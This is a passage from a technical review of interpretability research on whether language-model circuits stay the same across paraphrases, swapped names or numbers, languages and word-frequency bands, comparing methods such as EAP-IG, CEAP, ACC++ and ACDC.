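The low overlap for the bootstrap is odd, because bootstrap resampling is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size, so the first two rows should be similar. On IOI, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an average error of 0.66 with bootstrap resamples and 0.15 with fresh datasets, a difference too large to be chance. The original dataset and the newly generated ones probably differed in size or content. The fresh datasets are therefore the better comparison, and by that standard paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than drawing new prompts did. Feldhus and colleagues found much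 the same when they reworded the instructions for a grading task. Qwen2.5-7B's two circuits overlapped at 74.9%, against a split-half overlap of 65–70%.

Changing the search settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of scoring method and settings on one greater-than dataset with the instruction-trained Llama model, and compared each circuit with the median one. The lowest overlap, 0.086, came from a run that ranked edges by their median score over the prompts instead of the sum, and replaced activations with those from the corrupted prompt instead of an average activation.

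Part of that collapse in overlap is due to the circuits' different sizes. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared 3. Even if the larger had contained the smaller, the overlap would have been only 0.36. The standard settings gave a 16-edge circuit whose edges were all in the 28-edge circuit, for an overlap of 0.57. All three circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, so their errors are no basis for choosing among them.

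### Conductance and resampling variance

Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when new prompts come from the same source, and rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the prompts are worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a fixed circuit's faithfulness differs from one prompt to the next, and this difference can be large.

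To reduce resampling variance, they modified EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an edge's activity by the average slope along the blend from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The new method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step alone. If x^k is the blended input at step k of K, and a^k is one of the numbers the edge carries at that step, the result is

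Σ ∂M(x^k)/∂a · (a^(k+1) − a^k), for k = 0 to K − 1

This sum is the conductance of a, and an edge's score is the total over all the numbers it carries. The two methods give different results when an activation changes mostly at a point where the output is insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues constructed an example in which the activation moves as follows:

| Part of the blend | Change in the activation | Slope of the output | Effect on the output |
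|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The conductance is 2/3, which is exactly what the activation adds to the output. The EAP-IG score is the total change of 5/3 times the average slope of 2/3, or 1.11. A second activation in the example rises steadily by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, so it adds 1 to the output and scores 1 by either method. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation higher, although the second has the larger effect. (The EAP-IG scores printed in the paper are three times as large for both activations, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

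Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks components by their true effect when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer only partly meets this condition, because its components also take one another's output as input. The proof also covers the accuracy of the ranking, not its variance. If EAP-IG had the same error on every prompt, it would find the same wrong circuit every time. Conductance can reduce resampling variance only if those errors differ between prompts, which has to be tested by experiment.

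The team tested this on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B with the same three tasks. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit from each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template and used 200 steps for both methods. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful, so the new score made the circuits more reproducible but did not clearly make them better descriptions of the model.

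### Circuits of single prompts

A better score could not remove rephrasing variance if the model uses different edges for different phrasings. To test whether it does, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for each task, written in several templates, and used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each prompt. They then computed how much the circuits overlapped for every pair of prompts, and drew a map that places prompts close together when their edges have similar rankings.

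The clearest result was for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Noise in single-prompt circuits can't explain this split, because the method found similar circuits within each group even though the prompts differed in their nouns and verbs.

But the agreement templates are not paraphrases of one another. They include "The [noun] from the [nouns]", where the verb agrees with the first noun, and "The [nouns] said the [noun]", where it agrees with the last. The model has to carry the noun's number across several words in the first template, but in the second the noun is the last word of the prompt, so its number is already available where the model predicts the verb. This difference could by itself produce two groups of circuits. For the prompts "The senators like to watch television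 shows and" and "The teachers the parent", the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126, and the circuit from the first prompt reversed the model's preference on the second.

The IOI templates are closer to real rewordings. They use seven sentence frames, such as "Then, [A] and [B] had a lot of fun at the [place]", each with the two names in either order. The circuits again varied with the template, but they described GPT-2 small poorly. The team limited them to 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the network, and they still missed the target for faithfulness. Two random sets of 6,000 edges would already have an overlap of about 0.10.

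The greater-than templates use the same sentence and differ in the tens digit of the starting year, so they don't test rewording. GPT-2 small's circuits for nine of these templates formed a continuum without clear groups. Across the three tasks, the sharpest split came from the templates that differ most in structure.

Sample-wise variance came mostly from the faithfulness formula, which divides by the full model's change in preference between the corrupted and clean prompts. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as the distance of faithfulness from 1. If the circuit's change differs from the model's by 0.1, unfaithfulness is 0.2 when the model's change is 0.5, but 10 when the model's change is 0.01. For one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the team added more edges.

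Prompts with a small change in preference also tended to have their scores spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of the total score. A paraphrase that weakens the model's preference can therefore make a circuit look much worse even if the circuit's output is no further from the model's. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with small changes less influence. But when they compared templates, they chose the circuit size by the mean unfaithfulness across prompts. If a few extreme values raised that mean, the circuits were larger than necessary and included weak edges that are less likely to recur.

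### Why the results differ

An average over a dataset can be stable even when the circuits of single prompts vary. Suppose half of the prompts in every dataset follow template A and half follow template B, and the model uses 100 edges for A and a different 100 for B. Every large dataset will then give nearly the same average scores and circuit, even though A prompts and B prompts share no edges. Paraphrasing the dataset would not change its circuit much if the paraphrases contained a similar mix of templates. If paraphrasing turned every A prompt into a B prompt and left the B prompts alone, the edges for A would disappear from the circuit.

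The tasks differ too. Wu and colleagues found their clearest split on agreement, but Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase their agreement prompts. Those prompts all consist of "The" and a noun, so they could not have revealed a split between sentence structures. Both teams varied the wording on IOI, where the contrast is weaker. Méloux's team found IOI circuits of about 20 edges in GPT-2 small, while Wu's team allowed up to 6,000. A small circuit contains only the strongest edges, which may well recur under another wording even if thousands of weaker ones don't.

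*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) averages over many prompts but finds a separate circuit for each variant of a task. The variants differ in complexity, syntax or subject area. Depending on the task and model, the top 5% of edges in these circuits had an average overlap of between 0.30 and 0.66, compared with about 0.03 for random selections. The circuits have far more in common than Wu's two groups of agreement circuits, but mostly less than those from Méloux's paraphrased datasets. Not all of the variants are rewordings, since a more complex version of a problem is a different problem.

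The overlap also depends on which parts of the network researchers count. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks in five models. They kept the 10% of units with the highest scores for each example, then calculated the share of a typical circuit made up of units that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons. The study did not compare wordings, but it shows that the same model can look very consistent or very inconsistent from one example to the next, depending on the unit. Edges between heads and MLPs outnumber the components, so edges should overlap less even when the wording does not change.

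High overlap between circuits made of whole components can also be uninformative. In the same experiments, component circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56, and disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Many of the recurring components were MLPs that the model seems to need for almost everything. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. The choice of scoring method affected component circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG and relevance patching found component circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23.

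Some evidence from agreement itself counts against a general split between templates. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-1B with prompts such as "The key to the cabinet", where the verb agrees with "key". They reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one attention head, which carries the noun's grammatical number to the end of the prompt. To test the circuit, they ran the model on the singular prompt with the circuit's activations replaced by those from the plural one, and compared the resulting shift towards a plural verb with the shift from changing the noun itself.

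The circuit also worked on sentences with relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia. It produced 81–88% of the full shift in most variations. The exception was the simplest template, "The key", where the noun comes directly before the verb, so no attention head has to move the noun's number to another position.

This result is compatible with agreement templates falling into two groups in GPT-2 small. Yao and colleagues tested whether a circuit works on other templates, while Wu and colleagues counted shared edges. The two studies also used different models. Still, both results fit the idea that the noun's position matters more than the wording around it.

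### Weight-sparse models

A model might use one circuit for all templates if training left it with fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The models' circuits for 20 simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model with the same overall performance.

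One of these tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Gao and colleagues reduced the circuit for this task to two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the other detects whether it is single or double. The attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This procedure doesn't depend on whether the string belongs to a print statement or a function call, so one might expect a sparse model to use the same circuit for both.

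Wu and colleagues tested this with the same models. Their templates place the string in different kinds of code. In a second task, the models predict what follows "else" and "elif" in Python, where a colon comes immediately after "else" but a condition must come first after "elif". They found a circuit for each prompt, each containing about 5.2% of the edges, and averaged the overlap between prompts from different templates. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.03.

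| Model | Quotation marks | "else" and "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights have more overlap, but on the quotation-mark task they all have less than the dense model. The fairest comparison is between the dense model and the sparse model with 3.7 million weights, because they predict code about equally well. The sparse model has less overlap on the quotation-mark task and the same overlap on the other task.

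The overlap between circuits for the two unrelated tasks also rises with sparsity, by about as much as the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task does. A model with few connections may have to reuse the same components for many purposes. If so, more overlap between templates does not mean that the model has merged several procedures into one. Li and Subramani found the same difficulty with whole components. Studies therefore need to compare overlap between wordings with overlap between tasks.

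The test is limited, though, because these models' circuits probably contain many more edges than the tasks require, given their unfaithfulness of 0.001 to 0.004 on most comparisons in the table. The sparse models' circuits could share a small core across templates, like the one Gao's team described, while the surplus edges differ. Repeating the comparison with the smallest circuits that still work would show whether such a core exists.

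### Whether a task has one complete circuit

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They argue that people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways and that the model uses different circuits for different templates, so researchers can never be sure they have found every circuit. Altering a circuit to change the model's behaviour may therefore fail, or have the opposite effect, on a phrasing that nobody tested.

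The practical warning is sound, but endlessly many templates need not involve endlessly many circuits. GPT-2 small's 30 agreement templates (15 sentence frames, each in singular and plural) formed only two groups. If most new templates fell into one of those groups, describing both circuits would give researchers a nearly complete account. The evidence for different circuits also comes from measuring shared edges in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and the small coding models, and circuits with different edges may perform the same computation. The result for Pythia-1B suggests that a very small circuit can cover several sentence structures.

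The team also proposes redefining a task as the set of prompts for which a model uses the same circuit. By this definition, agreement in GPT-2 small would be two tasks, although it is one rule of grammar. The definition could help researchers predict where an intervention will work, but it makes the claim that a task has a single circuit true by definition. It also requires a threshold for counting circuits as the same, which would be hard to set for the greater-than prompts because their circuits change gradually. A more direct test of the pessimistic conclusion would be to keep adding templates and record how often a new one needs a circuit unlike any found before.

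## Circuits when two names or two numbers change places

Swapping two names or two numbers changes a prompt less than paraphrasing it does, because the swap keeps all the same words. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" still continues with "Mary" after the first two names change places, and 36 + 59 equals 59 + 36. If the circuit changes, new vocabulary can't be the reason. Researchers have compared the two name orders in some detail. They have also worked out much of how models add, but have hardly tested what happens when the numbers are swapped.

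### The original indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small completes IOI prompts. They started from the output and traced the influence back from one group of attention heads to the next. Their circuit has 26 heads, and its main groups work in three steps:

1. At the second "John", one group of heads detects that the name has already occurred and records where.
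2. At the last word of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pick up this record and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
3. The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the correct name, or 3.1 of 3.56 points. When the team switched off all the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads copied the name instead, and the preference fell by only 5%. The model can therefore give the same answer using different heads.

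The prompts came from 15 templates, each with the names in both orders. The team averaged its patching results over all the prompts, so a head that mattered in only one order would have shown about half the effect it had in that order.

In one experiment, the team separated the two orders by running the model on the original prompts but replacing the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on a variant. The example sentences in the table stand for the whole set of templates, and the last column gives the preference for "Mary" on the original prompt.

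| Variant that supplied the output | Repeated name | Where it first occurs | Preference for "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John …, John gave (unchanged) | John | Second | 3.55 |
| John and Mary …, John gave | John | First | −0.99 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | First | −3.16 |

If position and name each count as 1 when they match the original and −1 when they don't, the preference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, so position matters more. The variant in the second row differs from the original only in the order of the first two names, yet its output makes the model slightly prefer "John". The S-inhibition heads do the same job in both orders, so the set of heads is invariant under the swap, but the signal between them is equivariant, meaning that it has to change with the order.

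The three-step procedure depends only on the names, so it should work for any wording. It should fail when both names occur twice, because the second step then rules out both. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives her the milk. The preference for "Mary" fell to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the second "Mary" caused the errors, not the added length.

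These prompts add a statement about Mary, so they are not rewordings, but they still show a gap in the explanation. The procedure leaves no name to choose, but the model chose correctly about 77% of the time, so it must use some other cue.

### Tracing one prompt in a single pass

To find out whether the model uses different circuits for the two name orders, researchers have to trace individual prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using ACC++ (ACC is short for attention-causal communication). This method needs only one run of the model, on the original prompt, so researchers don't have to decide how to reword that prompt to make a matching corrupted version.

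The method explains why each attention head attends where it does. A head working at one word, the destination d, gives a score to every word s up to that point:

score(d, s) = x_d · Ω x_s = Σ σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the destination and source words, and Ω is a matrix that the head learned in training. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into channels, numbered k. Each channel has a direction u_k for the destination, a direction v_k for the source and a strength σ_k. A source word gets a high score if its content matches the destination's on a strong channel. The head then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1.

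ACC++ builds the circuit backwards from the answer:

1. It finds the components that directly raise the score of the correct answer.
2. For each head among them, it splits the residual stream at both words into the contributions of all earlier components, and splits each contribution by channel. One component's contribution on one channel is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight, using integrated gradients. It then removes signals, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
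4. It repeats the procedure for the earlier heads that sent those signals, until there are none left to trace.

The third step uses the weight instead of the score because the attention a word gets also depends on the other words' scores. In an invented example, a head scores "Kelly" at 3 and "Jack" at 1, which gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Removing a signal that adds 2 to "Kelly" alone makes the weights equal. Removing a signal that adds 1 to both names leaves the weights unchanged, so that signal doesn't belong in the circuit. An earlier version of the method used the scores and included many such signals. On IOI, switching to weights reduced GPT-2 small's average circuit from 639 edges to 154.

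These circuits explain less than those from activation patching in one respect, because signals are selected for their effect on a head's attention rather than on the answer. When the team removed selected signals from the model, IOI performance often fell, so many of them affect the answer too. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal, which leaves gaps wherever MLPs do much of the computation.

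### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues used the same 15 templates as Wang's team and wrote 100 prompts for each template in each name order, 3,000 in all. They traced the prompts that the model completed correctly and described each circuit as a set of edges labelled by channel. They then computed the Jaccard overlap for every pair of circuits and clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.

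GPT-2 small's circuits formed two separate groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups by template. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the templates, and name order made little consistent difference. In Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, circuits with the same name order tended to be close together, but several groups mixed both orders and many templates. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 small would have concluded that wording hardly matters for IOI, the opposite of what they would have concluded from Pythia-160M alone.

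Clustering groups circuits by relative similarity, so it would separate the two name orders even if circuits overlapped at 0.60 within an order and 0.55 between orders. The groups were least distinct when the team listed only the heads and MLPs in each circuit, more distinct with edges, and most distinct with edges labelled by channel. The two groups therefore share many components, and much of the difference between the groups is in what passes between those components.

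The result for GPT-2 small seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that the model's IOI circuits varied with the template. But their circuits had up to 6,000 edges and still described the model poorly. The circuits from ACC++ are about forty times smaller and contain only the signals that determine where heads attend. A change in wording could affect thousands of weak edges without affecting these signals.

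The team examined why two similar templates gave different circuits in Pythia, using the examples "When Marco and William were working at the store, Marco gave a computer to" and "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to". Most heads received closely matching signals in both. The main difference was that the second prompt contains "to" twice, so the model used one head an additional time to mark the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

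### One head with different signals

For each name order in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues picked the circuit that overlapped most, on average, with the others in its group. They added up the signals each head received and compared the totals between the two orders by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Many heads received similar signals in both orders. The clearest exception was head 9 in layer 9, one of the name movers in Wang's circuit. It copies the recipient's name to the output in both orders, but the signals it received at the last word had a negative similarity between the two.

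A language model wrote a short description of each signal after reading passages where the signal was strong. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the recipient is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". In ordinary text, the same kind of signal was strong for the 2 in "IRS-1 and IRS-2" (two proteins) and for a y-coordinate after an x-coordinate in computer code. An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at "to", so the name mover attends to "Kelly".

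In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the recipient, Justin, comes first, so that signal would pick out the wrong name. The name mover instead receives broader structural cues, described in terms such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Franco's team concludes that the model uses different mechanisms to identify the recipient in the two name orders.

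Part of the difference is expected from the 2022 circuit. Wang's team had already found that the position signal from the S-inhibition heads reverses when the names change places, and a reversed signal has a negative cosine similarity with the original. A single mechanism that marks the position of the repeated name could therefore explain the result at the last word.

The signals at the recipient's name are harder to explain this way, because their similarity was near zero, and a simple reversal should have made it negative there too. But both circuits also contain a signal that marks the recipient as a proper noun. Adding this shared signal to a reversed one can bring the total similarity close to zero, so this measurement doesn't show whether there are two mechanisms.

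The argument therefore depends heavily on the descriptions, which are uncertain. In an automated check of GPT-2 small's signals, a second language model judged whether a description fitted each of 40 passages, half of them chosen at random. Its median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and 63% of the signals passed a statistical test for having a meaningful description. The two example prompts also differ in template and names, not just name order. Tracing the same sentence with only the first two names swapped would make a cleaner comparison.

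### The same task in four languages

Translation changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Franco and colleagues wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four templates in both name orders, and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLPs involved were the same in all four languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language, so the circuit for a Spanish prompt was closer to that for a French prompt with the same name order than to that for a Spanish prompt with the names swapped.

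Gemma-2 2B also reused most of its components across languages, but its circuits grouped by language rather than by name order. This matches its English results, where name order had only a weak effect.

Circuits differed more between less closely related languages. In mGPT, the average distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with a measure of syntactic difference and at 0.88 with a measure of how distantly the languages are related. The figures for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84. These correlations use only six pairs drawn from four languages, so the pairs aren't independent. In Gemma, four other measures of language difference, including geographic distance, showed no significant correlation. The finding that languages reuse components is better supported, and it means that a list of heads could look the same in every language even though the signals between them differ.

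### How models add

Swapping the first two names in an IOI prompt changes which position holds the recipient. When adding two numbers, models do not use the method taught in school, and parts of their method may depend on the order of the numbers, even though swapping them does not change the task.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =", mainly in Llama-3-8B, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. Three attention heads carry the necessary information to the final position, one each for the first number, the operator and the second number. MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to do this.

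Each of these neurons follows a simple rule, which the team calls a heuristic. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when the result has a certain last digit, or when both numbers are equal. The active rules determine the answer together. The correct number fits more of them than other numbers do, so it gets the highest score. The team calls this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

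The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. On problems where a given rule applied, accuracy started at about 95%, and switching off all the neurons for that rule lowered it by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell less on other problems. The remaining rules still gave the right answer in most cases.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar division of work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to respond to one recognisable thing. An auxiliary network learns these directions.

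For 36 + 59, the graph shows two pathways. One adds rough sizes, so a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a sum near 92. The other adds last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. The same features were active when the team asked in a chat, "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?"

### 36 + 59 and 59 + 36

These two accounts predict what happens when the numbers change places. The table combines parts from both models. The neurons for even numbers and for the sum are examples of the types Nikankin's team found.

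| Part | 36 + 59 | 59 + 36 | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that copies the first number | Carries 36 | Carries 59 | Content moves |
| Head that copies the second number | Carries 59 | Carries 36 | Content moves |
| Head that copies the operator | Carries + | Carries + | None |
| Feature for last digits 6 and 9 | Active | Active | None |
| Neuron for a sum between 90 and 100 | Active | Active | None |
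| Neuron for an even first number | Active | Inactive | May change the circuit |
| Neuron for an even second number | Inactive | Active | May change the circuit |

The heads attend to fixed positions, so the same heads should appear in both circuits, with the contents of those positions exchanged. Lindsey and colleagues report that the feature for last digits responds to 6 and 9 in either order. Neurons that respond to the sum should not change either, since the sum is 95 both times.

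Swapping the numbers changes which neurons are active among those that respond to only one of the two numbers. If only the first number is even, the swap turns off the neuron for an even first number and turns on the one for an even second number. If these two neurons are equally strong, the answer gets the same support in both orders. But training doesn't guarantee such matched pairs, and Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons don't respond to some problems that their rule should cover. Support for 95 could therefore be stronger in one order than in the other, and the model could even get only one of them right.

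Circuits for the single prompts 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 would differ in these neurons. A circuit averaged over many random sums would contain the neurons for both positions and would hardly change if the numbers were swapped.

Both teams recorded activity for every pair of numbers in a range and displayed it as a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. If a neuron or feature responds the same way to both orders, its grid is symmetric about the diagonal. Measuring that symmetry for all the important neurons would show how much of the mechanism depends on the order, without new runs of the model.

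### Tests of operand order and number format

Direct tests of operand order are rare. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) groups sums by the number of digits in each operand and compares the circuits that Gemma-2-2B uses for them. The circuits for sums with the longer number first did not match those for sums with the longer number second. The paper takes this as a sign that the model does not follow commutativity (a + b = b + a). It argues that a model that had fully learned this rule could swap the numbers before adding and use one circuit for both orders.

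This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so it has to read the ones digits from different positions in 345 + 6 and 6 + 345. Two circuits can differ for that reason and still add in the same way. The comparison also doesn't test 36 + 59 against 59 + 36, because both numbers have two digits and the two sums therefore belong to the same group.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) compares sums written in digits with sums written in number words, such as "seven", in the model GPT-J. It ranks 4,096 neurons by their effect on the answer and compares the top 400 for each format. Half of them were the same (a Jaccard overlap of 0.33). The sums shared only 22–23% of their top neurons with a task that required retrieving a number without calculating, and 9–10% with questions about facts, which is no more than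 chance. Much of the overlap between digits and number words therefore can't be explained by both answers being numbers. Some difference was unavoidable, because the model has to produce "7" in one case and "seven" in the other.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared plain sums, Python code and word problems in three Llama-3 models. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The overlap between formats was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and it fell when they added more. Chance overlap rises with the number of neurons, so the formats appear to share a small core of neurons, while the others are more specific to one format. The shared neurons mostly followed the same type of rule in every format. When a model had succeeded in one format but failed in another,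 copying the shared neurons' activity from the first to the second corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction.

Different operations also share many neurons. Nikankin's team found that the top 200 neurons per layer for operations such as addition and multiplication had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54 in Llama-3-8B. So finding the same neurons in all three formats doesn't show that the model performs an operation the same way each time.

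The study by Naganna and colleagues also covers only the last part of the computation. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they examined MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards, at the final position, where the answer first becomes readable. By then the model has found the numbers in the text and identified the operation. A word problem should differ most from a plain sum in those earlier steps. Consistent with this, Naganna's team cites a finding by Mamidanna and colleagues that a small set of attention connections that brings the numbers to the final position in simple prompts did not work for word problems or code.

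## Whether circuits that look different do different work

Most comparisons so far count the edges or neurons that two circuits share. But the same computation often has many possible circuits, so low overlap doesn't prove that a model handles two prompts differently. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for two indirect object identification (IOI) circuits with as few common edges as possible. The circuits they found have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, an overlap of 0.04. Each circuit, run alone with all other edges set to zero, gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one on every test prompt.

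This shows what small parts of the network can do, which may differ from what the whole network does. A search program can combine edges in ways that the full model doesn't, and the test only required the correct name to score higher than the other one. When the team removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, although all but 96 edges of the second circuit were still in place. So unless those 96 edges are crucial to the second circuit, it is not an independent backup inside the model. Still, two circuits with almost no common edges can give the same answers, so researchers also need to test what a circuit does.

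### Running a circuit on other prompts

To score a transfer test, let f(i, j) be the faithfulness of the circuit from prompts i when it runs on prompts j. The loss from using the other set's circuit is

f(j, j) − f(i, j)

Both terms use the same test prompts, so a harder set of prompts does not by itself create a loss. If the loss is near zero in both directions, either circuit explains the behaviour on both sets, even if they share few edges. If there is a loss in only one direction, one circuit may include everything in the other and more. A loss in both directions is the best evidence for two mechanisms.

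Interchanging internal states tests the model without using a circuit, so errors in the circuit search cannot affect the result. The researcher runs two prompts with different correct answers, copies the residual stream at the last word from the first run into the second, and checks whether the model now gives the first prompt's answer. If this works as often when the two prompts are of different types as when they are of the same type, the later layers can use the state from either type. The test does not show how the earlier layers produced that state.

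### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used both tests on a task whose prompts have no meaning to preserve. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again. The model has to produce the target word next. The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, keeping word lengths similar across bands. Four sets of prompts each drew all their words from a single band, and a fifth set mixed the bands in their natural proportions.

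The team found circuits with ACDC, a program that goes through the edges and removes each one if doing so changes the model's output by less than a fixed threshold. They used five Pythia models, five sets of words and three fresh samples of prompts per set, which gave 75 circuits. The table compares circuits from the same band with circuits from different bands, then gives each circuit's average accuracy on its own band and on the others.

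| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Two circuits from different bands in the largest model share only about half of their edges, but repeated samples from one band differ almost as much. The circuits also work nearly as well on the other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou's team uses the term "phantom specialization" for this difference in structure with little difference in function.

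The circuits also share a common core if it includes edges found in most conditions, not just those found in all five. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions reach only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding every edge found in at least three conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in all four models with more than 70 million parameters.

The team also reports that adding a band's specific edges to the strict core helps the other bands 81–97% as much as it helps that band, but this figure is harder to interpret. They define specific edges as those that occur in only one condition, yet in every model the gain on the band itself equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The added edges therefore seem to include many that several bands share, and those would help the other bands too.

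Accuracy also depends on whether circuits are transferred from rare words to common ones or the reverse, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands are 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands are 72% accurate on rare words. The circuits for rare words are larger, which probably explains much of this difference. Rare words do change the computation in one respect, since the model's answer settles later for them (about 78–90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61–72%).

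Swapping states worked about equally well within a band and between bands. In the four larger models, at least 94% of swaps made the model give the other prompt's answer, and the rates within and between bands differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was close to the output (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). The state at that layer may already contain the answer, so two different methods of finding the target could both pass this test if they represented the answer in the same form.

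### Why one mechanism can give many circuits

ACDC can find different circuits in the same model because of a tiny difference between prompts. Suppose either of two edges, A and B, can carry the same information. If removing A changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, ACDC deletes A and then has to keep B. If the change is slightly above the threshold, ACDC keeps A and may delete B.

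The results fit this account. When the team ranked edges by EAP-IG score instead, 59–84% of the edges that ACDC had found in only one band ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three samples from a band, yet a circuit from one sample was as accurate on another sample's prompts as on its own.

The team also built a case where the mechanisms do differ, because a test that never found different mechanisms would have produced the same results. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it looks up the answer for the final token in a table it memorised during training, and ignores the tokens in between. Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, switching off the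 attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not lookup, and switching off the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

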